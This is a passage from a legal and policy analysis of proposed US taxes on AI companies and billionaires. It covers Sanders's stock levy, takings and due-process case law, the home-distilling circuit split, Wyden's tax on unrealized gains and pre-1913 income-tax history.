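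*A Wealth Tax on Corporations' Stock* (2022), by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, proposes a broader tax. Companies based in the G20 group of large economies would pay 0.2 percent of the value of their stock each year, and could pay in new shares. Bearer-Friend and Polcz describe their own tax as a narrower version of this one. If a company always paid in shares and the government kept them all, the government would need almost 350 years to own half of the company, while Sanders's tax would give it half in a day.

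Saez and Zucman's tax is a small yearly charge on the value of corporate stock, which makes it very close to the 1916 excise. If Congress imposed it for doing business as a corporation, the government could defend it with *Flint* and *Hecht* almost as they stand. It still looks more vulnerable than Sanders's tax in two ways, since Saez and Zucman call it a wealth tax and it does not depend on what a company does. Sanders's tax is tied to a clearer activity, but it takes so much at once that it is harder to describe as a charge for that activity.

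Congress could fix this by tying the number of shares owed to sales. If an AI company owed stock worth 3 percent of its AI revenue, the rate in Casar's bill, Anthropic would have owed $510 million in stock for the third quarter, or about 5.2 million shares at its first closing price. That tax would almost certainly be an excise, much like the tax on sugar refiners in *Spreckels*. But it would give the public about 0.03 percent of the company each quarter, so building a meaningful stake would take decades unless revenue grew much faster than the share price.

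### What the break-up and board rules rest on

Even if the stock tax is a valid excise, Congress needs authority for the rest of the bill. The taxing power lets it collect money, or perhaps shares. The Constitution also allows laws that are "necessary and proper" for carrying out Congress's other powers. In April 2026, two federal appeals courts disagreed about how far that clause extends the taxing power.

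They were considering a ban on distilling spirits at home. Congress enacted it in 1868 because evasion of the liquor tax was rampant, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Sixth Circuit holds home distilling ban is constitutional*. In *McNutt v. U.S. Department of Justice*, decided on April 10, the Fifth Circuit held that the ban exceeded Congress's power. Distillers owe the tax once the spirits exist, so the court reasoned that the ban stopped people from creating anything to tax. It found no "plain connection" between the ban and the taxing power. Judge Edith Jones warned that on the government's theory "remote work may be deemed a crime", as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reported.

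On April 21, the Sixth Circuit upheld the same provisions in *Ream v. U.S. Department of the Treasury*. Judge Raymond Kethledge reasoned that keeping stills out of homes helps the government inspect them and makes the tax harder to evade, according to a rehearing petition that the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) filed in *McNutt* in May. One of the other two judges would have dismissed the case because the plaintiff lacked standing to sue. *McNutt* binds federal trial courts in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, according to the Congressional Research Service.

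Sanders's break-up rule is connected to collecting his tax because the Treasury cannot take half of Google's AI business until that business has its own shares. A court could accept a requirement to create a separate company under Kethledge's reasoning. It might also do so under the Fifth Circuit's, because the rule would not prevent anything taxable from coming into existence.

But the bill goes much further than that. A ban on joint ventures, or on sharing a director with a company outside AI, does little to help the Treasury count or collect shares. Sanders would also have the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition, enforce the separation. Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest a lighter method, in which a company moves its AI into a new entity and hands over some of that entity's equity. That option would make it harder to argue that the tax requires a full break-up.

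The board rules are even further removed from collecting the tax, since they govern what the government does with its shares once it has them. Any shareholder can vote, and the government would need little extra authority to do the same. But allowing directors to sacrifice the other shareholders' interests would override state corporate law, which generally requires directors to serve the company and its shareholders.

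The power to regulate interstate commerce is a much better basis for both sets of rules. Somin (2026), in *Fifth Circuit Strikes Down Federal Law Banning Home Alcohol Distilleries*, points out that the *McNutt* court never considered whether that power could support the ban. The Commerce Clause covers a company that sells AI services nationwide much more clearly than a home still that makes whiskey for its owner. In 1935 Congress ordered the breakup of holding companies that controlled scattered electric and gas utilities, and the Supreme Court upheld the law under the Commerce Clause in *North American Co. v. SEC* (1946). A court that followed that decision would probably uphold Sanders's separation rule even if the rule were unconnected to a tax.

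The commerce power would not justify the transfer of shares if the 50 percent levy failed as a tax. Congress can use that power to regulate a company or break it up, but if the government used it to acquire half of the company, the Fifth Amendment would probably require the government to pay.

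## Whether a tax paid in shares is a taking of property

A tax that courts accept as a valid excise must still satisfy the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which requires just compensation, and its Due Process Clause, which limits arbitrary taxes. If Sanders's stock tax were a taking, the Treasury would owe the fair market value of the shares it received, so the public would gain nothing from the exchange. For Anthropic, that value is about $875 billion at the first day's closing price.

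### What separates a tax from a taking

An ordinary tax needs no compensation because paying the money back would cancel the tax. Taxpayers benefit indirectly, through roads, courts and defense. A taking, however, puts the burden of a public benefit on whoever happens to own what the government wants. If a state runs a highway across one farm, everyone can use the road but only the farmer loses land. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), the Supreme Court explained that the Takings Clause stops government from "forcing some people alone to bear public burdens" that the public should share.

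Glogower finds three signs of a taking in the case law: the government takes from a particular owner instead of a broad class, demands a particular piece of property instead of money, and wants the property for a particular project instead of general spending.

The number of payers only modestly helps Sanders's opponents, because his bill defines the taxed class by activity and size and would reach chipmakers and data centers as well as model developers. The bill's threshold is easier to attack. Eric Kades, a law professor, argues for a "Continuous Burdens Principle", under which a tax may not treat people in similar economic circumstances in dramatically different ways. Sanders's bill would plainly fail that test, because its tax jumps from nothing to half a company's stock at the $200 million threshold. Courts have not adopted the principle.

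How the proceeds would be used suggests that the measure is a tax rather than a taking. Sanders would put the shares in a separate fund, but Congress also sends fuel taxes to a highway fund and payroll taxes to Social Security, and his fund has broader purposes than either.

The hardest question is what the government may demand. The Supreme Court has considered payment in goods twice, with opposite results.

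### Oyster shells and raisins

Maryland's oyster beds were running out in the 1920s, and experts advised the state to return empty shells to them because young oysters grow on shells. A 1927 law therefore required every oyster packer to buy a $25 license and give the state 10 percent of its empty shells, or their value in money if the state preferred. Leonard & Leonard, which had packed 50,000 bushels in 1926, offered the license fee but refused to give up the shells, calling the demand a taking.

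Justice James McReynolds rejected the claim for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Leonard & Leonard v. Earle* (1929). The packers conceded that Maryland could tax their business in money. McReynolds reasoned that since the state could have demanded 10 percent of the shells' value, it could demand 10 percent of the shells. The result for the packer was "not materially different", because packers cared about shells only for the money they could get by selling them. He added that the shells were worth little and that the state would use them to help the packers' own trade.

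The raisin case arose from a New Deal-era program that kept prices up by holding part of the crop off the market. A federal committee claimed 47 percent of the raisin crop in 2002–03 and 30 percent in 2003–04. It could sell the raisins or give them away, and growers received any net proceeds. Those proceeds were less than the cost of production in the first year and zero in the second. Marvin and Laura Horne, who grew and packed raisins in California, refused to hand any over. The government fined them the value of the missing raisins, about $480,000, and added a penalty of roughly $200,000.

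The Hornes won *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* in 2015 by a vote of eight to one, though three of the eight wanted a lower court to reconsider the remedy (Morrison, 2015). Those three thought the higher prices the program produced might already have compensated the growers. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented because the growers kept a right to any proceeds and so had not lost every interest in the raisins.

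The government had relied on *Leonard*. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that "raisins are not like oysters", as The New York Times reported, because raisins are private property. Wild oysters in Maryland belonged to the state, which could set terms for anyone who wanted them.

That account of the 1929 decision is surprising, because McReynolds did not rely on public ownership of the oysters and mentioned that some of them came from Virginia and New Jersey. The Maryland court whose judgment he was reviewing had made the point about public ownership. Roberts also rejected the kind of reasoning McReynolds had used. The government could have limited how many raisins the Hornes sold, at the same cost to them, but Roberts wrote that the Constitution "is concerned with means as well as ends". *Leonard* remains a precedent, though a court that follows *Horne* could confine it to goods that began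 as public property.

### Demands for money

Courts have generally been more willing to uphold demands for money than demands for specific property. In 1992 Congress made companies that had once employed coal miners pay for the miners' health care in retirement. Eastern Enterprises had left the coal business in 1965, yet it faced a bill of $50 million to $100 million. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled for the company by five votes to four. Four justices, led by Sandra Day O'Connor, found a taking because the burden was severe, reached back decades and bore little relation to anything Eastern had promised. Justice Anthony Kennedy cast the fifth vote because he thought the law violated the Due Process Clause. He thought the Takings Clause did not apply, because the law imposed a debt without claiming any particular property. The four dissenters agreed that the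 Takings Clause did not apply, but they would have upheld the law.

Lower courts therefore had to decide whether to follow a majority made up of one concurring justice and four dissenters. In *Commonwealth Edison v. United States* (2001), an Illinois utility challenged the federal assessment for cleaning up uranium enrichment plants, which Union Electric later contested as a direct tax. The full Federal Circuit followed the five justices in *Eastern* and held that an obligation to pay money is not a taking. It also found no due process violation, because Congress could rationally charge the utilities that had benefited from the enrichment.

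The Supreme Court limited that idea in *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013). Coy Koontz wanted to build on 3.7 acres of his Florida land, much of it wetland. Officials told him to shrink the project or pay to improve public wetlands miles away. The Court held 5–4 that a demand for money in exchange for a land permit, like a demand for land, must be connected to the project's harm and roughly proportional to it. Justice Samuel Alito distinguished *Eastern* because this demand was tied to one parcel. He also wrote that taxes are not takings. Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, would have kept a simple line between an order to pay money and the seizure of "a specific property interest".

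In *Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023), Geraldine Tyler owed about $15,000 in property tax, interest and penalties on a Minneapolis condominium. The county seized it, sold it for $40,000 and kept all the proceeds. A unanimous Court held that the county could take the home to collect the tax but that keeping the extra $25,000 was a taking. Under that ruling, a government can seize shares to satisfy an unpaid tax if it returns the surplus. The ruling is less useful to Sanders because his bill sets the tax as a fraction of the company, so there is no dollar debt against which to measure a surplus.

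### Whether shares resemble shells, raisins or cash

Sanders's academic allies compare a tax paid in shares to the tax paid in oyster shells in *Leonard*. McReynolds called the shells "ordinary articles of commerce", and Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that corporate equity readily fits the same description. They were more guarded in their original article, calling fungibility the most substantial hurdle. Property is fungible when one unit is as good as another, as dollars are. They noted that businesses often treat listed stock as equivalent to cash, but that no court had tested the point for a tax.

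The fact that shares are fungible doesn't decide whether a tax paid in them is a taking. Raisins of a given grade are fungible too, and the Hornes still won their takings claim. Money differs because a taxpayer can raise it from anyone and choose what to give up for it. Anthropic could pay a cash tax by borrowing, selling a business or cutting costs, but only Anthropic can issue Anthropic stock. OpenAI's shares are even less like cash, since they had no public price in the autumn of 2026.

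Sanders's demand for shares also differs in purpose from Maryland's demand for oyster shells. Maryland wanted the shells for the oyster beds but would accept their value in money. Sanders wants the votes and board seats that come with stock, and a company could not satisfy his bill by paying the same value in cash. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), the law professor Ilya Somin treats this as strong evidence of a taking, because control over how property is used is a central part of owning it. He warns that if the label "tax" were enough to avoid a taking, the government could take a house by calling the seizure a tax payable in land-use rights.

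Sanders could try to use Roberts's distinction by arguing that AI, like a wild oyster, comes from a public resource. He says AI is "based on the collective knowledge of humanity". But Maryland owned its oysters, while the United States does not own the books and code that companies used to train their models. Private authors hold the copyright in much of that material. Somin adds that nearly every product depends on inherited knowledge, so the argument would let the government seize almost anything.

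The defenders could also argue that a company gives up the stock in exchange for a privilege, as Maryland said of its packing license. Wake (2020), a lawyer for a small-business group, reads *Horne* as generally forbidding the government from conditioning the right to do business on handing over identified assets. Roberts similarly wrote that selling produce is not a special benefit the government may withhold until a grower gives up his rights. The same reasoning would seem to apply to selling AI services.

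Another difficulty is that *Leonard* involved a state. McReynolds quoted an older opinion describing the power to collect taxes in goods as "original in the States". Congress has only the powers the Constitution gives it. In his 2012 health insurance opinion, Roberts described its taxing power as limited to making a person "pay money into the Federal Treasury". He was contrasting a tax with a command, not ruling on payment in goods, so the remark is not binding, but a court that wanted to strike down a tax paid in shares would probably quote it.

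*Horne* concerned raisins that the government would physically carry away. Echeverria and Blumm (2016) observe that the decision raises questions about other personal property, including patents. The Takings Clause also protects intangible property. In *Webb's Fabulous Pharmacies v. Beckwith* (1980), the Supreme Court found a taking when a Florida county kept more than $100,000 of interest on a private fund held by a court. A law that ordered shareholders to surrender half their existing shares would therefore closely resemble the raisin program. Sanders's bill instead requires the company to issue new shares.

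### Whether dilution confiscates anything

Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that issuing new shares "does not confiscate the shares previously held, but simply dilutes their value". That is literally true, since every shareholder would have the same number of shares after the tax as before.

Suppose a company worth $100,000 has 1,000 shares and its founder owns 100 of them. Her 10 percent stake is worth $10,000. If the government seized half of every holding, she would have 50 of 1,000 shares. If the company issued 1,000 new shares to the government instead, she would have 100 of 2,000. Either way, the government would own half the company, and she would own 5 percent, worth $5,000, with 5 percent of the votes.

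Each side therefore has to rely on form for one half of its argument and on economic effect for the other. The defenders say that *Leonard* covers shares because courts should consider the economic effect of a payment rather than its form, but their defense of dilution needs courts to consider only form. The challengers rely on *Horne*, in which the form of the government's action mattered, but their objection to dilution needs a court to consider what the old shares lose when new ones are issued.

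The challengers' position is easier to repair. A share is a claim to a fraction of a company's profits, assets and votes, so a law that transfers half of that fraction arguably takes property, even if the shareholders keep their certificates. The defenders can reply that many laws, including an ordinary corporate tax, lower the value of shares without taking them. But dilution ordered by Congress gives the government the votes and future profits that the shareholders lose, which a corporate tax does not, so the defenders' claim seems too weak to justify a 50 percent levy by itself.

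The government has already faced a lawsuit over dilution. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG, and in return the government received stock equal to 79.9 percent of the company. Starr International, a large AIG shareholder, sued. In 2015 a trial judge found that the government had no authority to demand the stock, but awarded no damages because the shares would have been worthless without the rescue. In *Starr International v. United States* (2017), the Federal Circuit threw out the finding without deciding whether the dilution was lawful, because the claim belonged to AIG and not to its shareholders.

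By that reasoning, an Anthropic founder might be unable to sue for compensation on her own, but Anthropic could. The company could also argue on its own behalf that it would lose the chance to sell 18 billion shares to investors. The defenders would answer that unissued shares are not an asset a company owns, but neither position is settled.

### A 50 percent rate and a tax on past activity

Under the Takings Clause, the rate of a tax paid in shares matters less than whether the government may demand shares without paying for them. If it may not, a 1 percent levy would be a taking, as a 50 percent levy would. Somin cites *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), in which the Supreme Court found a taking when a New York law made a landlord accept a small cable installation on her building. If a demand for shares is equivalent to a demand for cash, even a 50 percent rate doesn't make the tax a taking.

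Courts have almost always refused to strike down taxes for being too high. In *Brushaber v. Union Pacific Railroad* (1916), a shareholder challenged the 1913 income tax partly because it taxed richer people at higher rates. All eight justices who took part upheld it. Chief Justice Edward White wrote that the Due Process Clause generally does not limit the taxing power, except when a law is so arbitrary that it is a "confiscation of property" rather than a tax.

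The exception has had little effect on federal tax rates. The top estate tax rate was 77 percent for more than three decades. In *McCray v. United States* (1904), the Court upheld a tax of 10 cents a pound on yellow margarine, 40 times the rate on white margarine, and held that the taxing power has no limits except those the Constitution states. Suggs (2023) contrasts that principle with *Horne*. The two are compatible, since the Takings Clause is one of the stated limits, but *McCray* makes it hard to argue that a tax is a taking because of its rate alone. In *Pittsburgh v. Alco Parking* (1974), the Court unanimously upheld a 20 percent tax on parking lots' gross receipts, even though the city ran competing lots and private operators said the tax left them unable to make a profit.

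The comparison with the estate tax gives Sanders's proposal only limited support. The estate tax applies when property passes to someone else, and heirs pay it in money. His tax would take half of an operating company on one day, with no sale or death. A one-time tax is easier to defend than a 50 percent tax every year, which would leave private owners with an eighth of the company after three years. But the one-time limit does little for a shareholder who has already lost half her stake. This tax could test White's exception if any modern federal tax could, though the challengers would still do better to attack the form of payment.

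The bill would apply from 2026 even if Congress passed it later, which raises a separate due process question. In *United States v. Carlton* (1994), an executor had bought $11.2 million of stock in the phone company MCI and sold it at a loss two days later to a plan for MCI's employees, using a new deduction that saved the estate about $2.5 million. A year later Congress closed the loophole retroactively, and all nine justices upheld the change. Justice Harry Blackmun stressed that Congress had a legitimate purpose and had reached back only a modest period.

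O'Connor agreed but wrote that reaching back beyond the year before the legislative session would raise serious constitutional questions. A stock tax covering 2026 would stay within her limit if it passed in 2027, but not if it passed in 2029. The limit matters mainly for companies that stopped selling AI before the law passed, since the others would owe the tax on current activity. Bearer-Friend and Polcz favor having the option of a retroactive tax to stop companies from restructuring to avoid it, a purpose similar to the one the Court accepted in *Carlton*.

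The novelty of the tax is a greater risk. In *Untermyer v. Anderson* (1928), the Supreme Court refused to let the first federal gift tax reach gifts made shortly before it became law. In *Carlton*, Blackmun distinguished *Untermyer* because it involved a wholly new tax, and he noted that it came from a period when courts reviewed economic laws much more strictly. A tax on half a company's stock would be new. The government could cite the repatriation tax in *Moore*, which reached profits going back to 1986. The Ninth Circuit upheld that tax against a due process challenge. The Moores did not pursue that challenge in the Supreme Court, and Kavanaugh left room for future ones.

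### A cash tax that companies may pay in shares

Congress could remove much of the takings problem by stating the tax in dollars and letting the company pay in cash or shares. The company would then owe money, as the utilities did in *Commonwealth Edison*, and could use shares if it were short of cash. Saez and Zucman's proposed 0.2 percent tax on corporate stock would work this way.

Governments already accept property as payment for taxes owed in cash. Ohio let businesses pay in bitcoin for ten months in 2018 and 2019, and eleven companies did, including Overstock.com (Bearer-Friend 2021). The IRS can also seize and sell a delinquent taxpayer's property, but it has to refund any proceeds above the debt.

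The company must be the one to choose between paying in shares and paying in cash. Maryland could choose between shells and money in *Leonard*, but if the Treasury had that choice, it could insist on shares and raise the same problem as in *Horne*. The cash price must also be a real alternative. The Hornes could have kept their raisins by paying the fine, but that option did not save the program, because the fine punished them for refusing to give up property.

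At a 50 percent rate, the option to pay in cash would be mostly theoretical. Anthropic would owe about six times the cash, short-term investments and credit it had available at the end of September. A court might question whether an option that no company could use is a real choice. The government would reply that taxpayers without enough cash often have to give up property, and that this does not turn their tax into a taking.

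The government's stake in the company would depend on the price at which the Treasury accepts the shares. If the Treasury credited Anthropic with $97.17 a share, the price before the tax, 9 billion new shares would cover the tax and the government would own a third of the company. If it used the price after the new shares had diluted the old ones, about $48.60, Anthropic would have to issue 18 billion shares and the government would own half.

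At a lower rate, companies could realistically choose between paying in cash and paying in stock. Anthropic could pay a tax of 3 percent of its revenue from cash on hand, and a company that preferred to keep its cash could issue stock instead. Such a tax would very probably survive a takings challenge. But even with a cash option, a court could still class a levy on the value of a company's stock as a direct tax, and any company with enough money could keep the government off its board by paying in cash.

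## Yearly taxes on billionaires' unrealized gains

Congress could avoid the dispute over payment in shares by taxing an AI founder in dollars on each year's rise in the value of her stock. She would owe the tax even if she sold nothing, so its constitutionality would depend on the question the Supreme Court left open in *Moore*. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, published a plan for such a tax in 2021. He introduced the current version, the *Billionaires Income Tax Act* (2025), on September 17, 2025, with 20 cosponsors. According to PolicySoup's *S. 2845 (119th) Bill Overview*, it was still in committee in June 2026. Like Sanders's bill, it will lapse when the current Congress ends.

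### Who would pay Wyden's tax

The tax would apply to people who, in each of the previous three years, had income above $100 million or assets worth more than $1 billion after debts. The sponsors expect it to affect fewer than 1,000 people and raise $500 billion, according to Don't Mess With Taxes' *Billionaires Income Tax Act would affect fewer than 1,000*. A founder whose fortune first passed $1 billion at the end of 2025 would become subject to the tax in 2028. The bill would continue to cover billionaires for ten years after they give up US citizenship.

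At the end of each year, the bill treats the owner of traded assets, such as listed shares, as if she had sold them at that day's price. She pays long-term capital gains tax on the increase, at a top rate of 23.8 percent, which includes a 3.8 percent tax on investment income. The bill then raises her recorded cost to the new price, so she does not pay again on the same gain.

Owners pay no yearly tax on private assets, such as real estate or a stake in an unlisted company. They pay when they sell, plus a "deferral recapture amount", which Senator Fetterman's office (2025) describes as "akin to interest" on the postponed tax. The government therefore does not have to value private companies every year.

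Some unlisted shares would count as traded, though. The bill's definition includes assets that are readily traded on a secondary market or available on an online platform that regularly matches buyers with sellers. The Treasury could add any asset it can reasonably value each year. OpenAI's shares might therefore come under the yearly tax before the company lists them. Greg Brockman's tax would be about $2.4 billion higher at the valuation investors were discussing in September 2026 than at the March valuation.

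### How the tax would treat a $20 billion gain

Suppose a founder paid nothing for her shares in a listed company, and her stake rises by $20 billion in a year. Under current law she owes no tax on that gain until she sells, but under Wyden's bill she would owe 23.8 percent of it that year, or $4.76 billion.

If she had no other money, she would have to sell almost a quarter of her shares. She would owe little or no further tax on the sale, because the bill would already have raised her cost basis to the year-end price. At Anthropic's first closing price, $4.76 billion is about 49 million shares. If six founders each sold that many, they would put almost a third as many shares on the market as the company did in its initial offering.

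The first year under the tax could be the hardest, because that year's tax covers everything the shares have gained since the founder got them. A founder whose zero-cost stake was worth $20 billion when she first came under the tax would owe $4.76 billion even if the share price had not changed that year. The bill lets her pay the first year's tax in five equal installments of $952 million, but if she sells some of the shares, the matching part of the unpaid balance is due immediately. The bill also lets some founders treat up to $1 billion of stock in one company as a private asset. Only people who come under the tax before 2027 can do this, so anyone who became a billionaire after 2023 would not qualify unless a new version of the bill changed the date.

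If the shares fall by $12 billion the next year, the founder can carry the loss back against gains taxed in the previous three years. She would get back about $2.86 billion, leaving a total tax of $1.9 billion, which is 23.8 percent of the $8 billion she still has. But if the price holds steady for three more years before falling, the year of the gain is too far back. She could use the loss against future gains but would get no refund, and would have paid $4.76 billion on a stake now worth $8 billion. AI shares are volatile enough for this to be a real risk, and challengers could cite it as an example of a tax on money the owner never had.

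Now suppose the company is private, and the founder was already a billionaire under the tax when she started it. Ten years later she sells her shares for $20 billion. The bill spreads the gain evenly over the ten years and calculates a tax of $476 million on each year's $2 billion. It then charges interest as if she had owed each of those sums at the time, at a rate one percentage point above a federal short-term rate. At 5 percent, the interest is about $1.2 billion. She pays it on top of the ordinary tax of $4.76 billion, so the government collects about 30 percent of her gain.

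The interest cannot exceed 29 percent of the gain. Adding the 20 percent capital gains tax, the total can reach 49 percent, or 52.8 percent with the tax on investment income.

Spreading the gain evenly is simple but inaccurate. If the private shares had gained all $20 billion in the first year, fair interest on the nine-year delay would be about $2.6 billion, more than twice what the bill would charge. If the whole gain had come in the last year, the founder would pay $1.2 billion for a delay that never happened. AI companies often gain most of their value early or in sudden jumps, so the rule could reward some founders for staying private.

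### The 25 percent minimum tax

President Joe Biden's last two budgets proposed a minimum tax of 25 percent on the total income of households worth more than $100 million, counting unrealized gains as income. A founder with a $20 billion gain and no other income would have owed $5 billion and could have paid the first year's tax in nine installments.

The payment would have counted toward the capital gains tax she owed when she sold, and she would have got some of it back if her shares lost enough value. Households with less than a fifth of their wealth in traded assets could have left out their private assets and paid a charge of up to 10 percent of the gain when they sold them. The founder of a private AI company would probably have chosen that option. The lower threshold would also have covered some early employees whom Wyden's bill would miss.

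Calling the payment an advance would not settle the constitutional question. The government collects tax on wages in advance, but the worker has already earned them. A founder would owe tax in advance on a sale she might never make, even if the Court held that she had no income yet.

The idea still had support in 2026, though it had no prospect of passing Congress that year. In June, Governor Gavin Newsom of California called for a national minimum tax on anyone with a net worth above $100 million (Fortune, 2026). He argued that the federal government should tax billionaires because they can move out of a state to avoid its taxes. In *It's time for a national billionaires' tax and a new social compact*, he presented the tax as part of a wider rewrite of the tax code.

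After the midterm elections, *Democrats Eye New Wealth Taxes, Even as California Ballot Initiative Falters* (Rainey, 2026) described renewed interest among congressional Democrats in taxing the rich. One plan, from Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, would add a surtax on incomes above $1 million and raise the top capital gains rate to 35.8 percent. The plan avoids the dispute over taxing unrealized gains, but a founder who kept her shares would still owe no tax on their gains.

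### Taxes that already apply without a sale

Wyden's supporters can point out that the tax code already taxes some people on gains before they sell. Kyle Pomerleau of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research group, acknowledged this in an interview with Roll Call (2021) but called Wyden's plan "a big, fundamental change". The constitutional question is whether the existing rules show that Congress can tax unsold gains generally or only in special circumstances.

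Section 1256 of the tax code covers futures contracts, which are agreements to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. Since 1981, traders have had to treat any contract they hold at the end of the year as if they had sold it. In *Murphy v. United States* (1993), a trader argued that this taxed income he had not realized. The Ninth Circuit upheld the rule because futures exchanges settle accounts in cash every day, so a trader can withdraw a gain as soon as it arises. Under the doctrine of constructive receipt, people have income once they are free to take it. The court declined to decide whether Congress could tax unrealized gains on capital assets more generally.

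The constructive receipt argument for taxing futures gains each year is weaker for listed AI shares. A founder can sell the shares on any trading day but has to give them up to get cash, whereas a futures trader can take out the gain and keep the contract. Section 1256 also covers some options and currency contracts that do not pay their holders in cash each day, which gives the government a better argument, because it is hard to explain the validity of those taxes by constructive receipt.

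Section 475 requires securities dealers to value most of their inventory at market prices each year and pay tax on the change. The usual reply to treating this as a precedent is that dealers buy securities to sell them, so the rule only measures the profits of a trading business. Other active traders can choose the same method, and by choosing it they consent to it. A founder who has held her company's shares since it began isn't a dealer, and Wyden's bill doesn't let her choose whether to use the method.

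One provision of the bill lets owners of private assets name a value for them in the first year, pay tax on the gain at once, and stop interest from building up on it. This provision should survive any realization requirement because it is voluntary.

The exit tax in section 877A is harder to reconcile with a requirement that gains be realized before they are taxed. It applies to people who give up their citizenship and have a net worth of at least $2 million or have paid a lot of income tax. The law treats them as having sold nearly everything they own the day before they leave, with an exemption for part of the gain. They may owe the tax on shares in a private company even if they have no cash and nothing about the shares has changed. Opponents reply that leaving is voluntary and that this is the government's last chance to collect the tax. Both points are true, but neither makes the gain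 realized, so a strict realization rule would put the exit tax in doubt. The Supreme Court has never ruled on it.

Original-issue discount is the difference between a bond's price when the borrower issues it and the larger sum the borrower will repay. Suppose an investor pays $614 for a new bond that will pay $1,000 in ten years and nothing before then. Her return is 5 percent a year, so she reports about $31 of income in the first year, although she receives no money. Her taxable income depends on the interest the borrower has promised to pay, so the bond's market price doesn't affect it. This rule is a poor model for a tax on the Anthropic founder's gain, because nobody has promised to pay her any set amount for her shares.

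None of the four rules closely resembles a general yearly tax on the shares of long-term owners. But they count against the claim that income always requires a sale or payment, and Kavanaugh's warning in *Moore* about a fiscal calamity covered the rules on futures and bonds. To strike down Wyden's tax but keep these rules, the justices will need a theory that distinguishes the tax from the rules, and constructive receipt and consent do not cover every case.

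### What Congress taxed before 1913

The historical case for Wyden's tax begins with the Civil War. In *Brief of John R. Brooks and David Gamage as Amici Curiae*, filed with the Supreme Court in support of the government in *Moore*, law professors Brooks and Gamage (2023) argue that the Sixteenth Amendment restored the power to tax income that Congress had before *Pollock*, and that Congress had used that power to tax unrealized gains.

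The income tax of 1864 counted a shareholder's part of a company's profits as income, "whether divided or otherwise". It also counted interest owed but not yet paid, if the lender could expect to collect it, and the "increased value" of livestock, "whether sold or on hand". A shareholder in two companies refused to report profits that the companies had invested in land, machinery and raw materials. In *Collector v. Hubbard* (1870), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against him and wrote that Congress could tax profits before the companies divided them as well as after.

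Congress included unpaid interest again in the 1894 tax that *Pollock* struck down. Some states also taxed income that people had not received. Virginia taxed undistributed profits, and from 1911 Wisconsin taxed homeowners on the rent their own homes could have earned.

Brooks and Gamage's most surprising evidence comes from the 1909 corporate tax, which was in force while the states were voting on the Sixteenth Amendment. In 1910 the Treasury told companies to report every increase in the value of their unsold property as income. The next year it limited this to increases that a company had entered in its own books, and it applied the rule to securities. Brooks and Gamage believe they were the first modern scholars to notice these rulings. In *The Original Meaning of the Sixteenth Amendment*, they add that the Treasury kept the same approach for corporations until 1918.

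This evidence supports the tax in *Moore* better than it supports Wyden's. Most of it concerns profits that a company had already earned or interest that a borrower already owed. The livestock rule did tax a rise in value, but Brooks and Gamage found no evidence showing whether anyone enforced it. The Treasury's rulings applied to a tax that the Supreme Court upheld as an excise on doing business, and after 1911 they affected only companies that had chosen to record the gain. About two years after ratification, a federal appeals court rejected the Treasury's reading of the 1909 law, reasoning that a company does not get richer by writing a new estimate in its books. None of these examples is a tax on an individual's gains from rising share prices.

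Brooks and Gamage also make an argument that applies directly to price gains. When someone sold property under the 1909 and 1913 taxes, courts and the Treasury treated only the gain since the tax took effect as taxable. If income arose only at the moment of sale, the whole gain would have been income of that year. Courts and the Treasury therefore seem to have thought that income built up as the property rose in value, and that the sale only fixed the time for paying. This is good evidence of how they thought, but it does not show that they would have approved a tax with no sale at all.

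The other side relies on the word "derived" in the amendment, which Thomas and Barrett read in *Moore* as requiring realization. Brooks and Gamage answer that the 1864 law also taxed income "derived from any kind of property" yet counted unpaid interest and unsold livestock, so Congress evidently did not think the word excluded them. In their view, the phrase "from whatever source derived" was meant to overturn *Pollock*, which had made the need for apportionment depend on where income came from.

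Thomas Lee, Lawrence Solum, James Phillips and Jesse Egbert object that all this shows only what "income" meant to lawyers and accountants. They searched large collections of writing from the period and concluded that ordinary readers did not use the word for unrealized gains. Americans for Tax Reform (2023), a group that campaigns against tax increases, made a similar case to the Court from dictionaries, early decisions and state statutes. Brooks and Gamage reply that the amendment refers to "taxes on incomes", which Americans had known since the Civil War, so readers could understand the phrase from those taxes without a definition. They also found no major dictionary of the time that used "realize" to define income.

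The search of ordinary writing is a fair test if the amendment's meaning depends on what typical voters thought one word meant. It matters less if they saw the amendment as a way to reverse *Pollock*, and Brooks and Gamage quote many newspapers that described it that way. But a voter could have wanted the old income tax back without knowing about the livestock clause. Tobin (2026) also argues that Congress taxed unrealized gains before the amendment and immediately after it. The four justices who have endorsed a realization requirement knew much of this history and were not persuaded.

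### Charging interest when the owner sells

The Tax Policy Center expects a tax on billionaires' unrealized gains to fail if either Roberts or Kavanaugh joins those four justices. Congress would not need either vote if it dropped the yearly tax and applied the bill's interest charge to listed shares as well. The founder would then owe nothing until she had sold her stock and received the money, so her gain would meet even the strictest definition of income.

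Congress has used nearly the same method since 1986 for Americans who own shares in certain foreign investment companies. When these shareholders sell, the law spreads the gain over the years they held the shares and adds interest.

A challenger could still argue that interest implies an earlier debt. If Congress could not tax the founder in the third year, she owed nothing then, and the government has no reason to charge her for paying late. But the interest is just a way of setting the rate on a gain that she has now realized. The tax code already taxes gains at different rates depending on how long the owner held the asset, though it currently favors longer ownership. Congress could avoid the word "interest" by publishing a table of rates that rise with each year of ownership.

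A charge at sale might collect nothing for decades, while a yearly tax would collect $4.76 billion in the year of the gain. Wyden's bill limits the delay by treating gifts and deaths as sales, but a founder in her forties could still keep her shares, hoping that a later Congress will repeal the charge. Congress could combine the methods by taxing listed shares each year and applying the interest charge if a court strikes down the yearly tax.

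### A government claim that grows until the sale

The law professors Brian Galle, David Gamage and Darien Shanske proposed another method, the unliquidated tax reserve account (ULTRA), in *Solving the Valuation Challenge* (2023). The owner of a hard-to-value asset pays no cash at first. Instead, the government records a claim to a percentage of the asset, with no votes or control, and collects when the owner sells.

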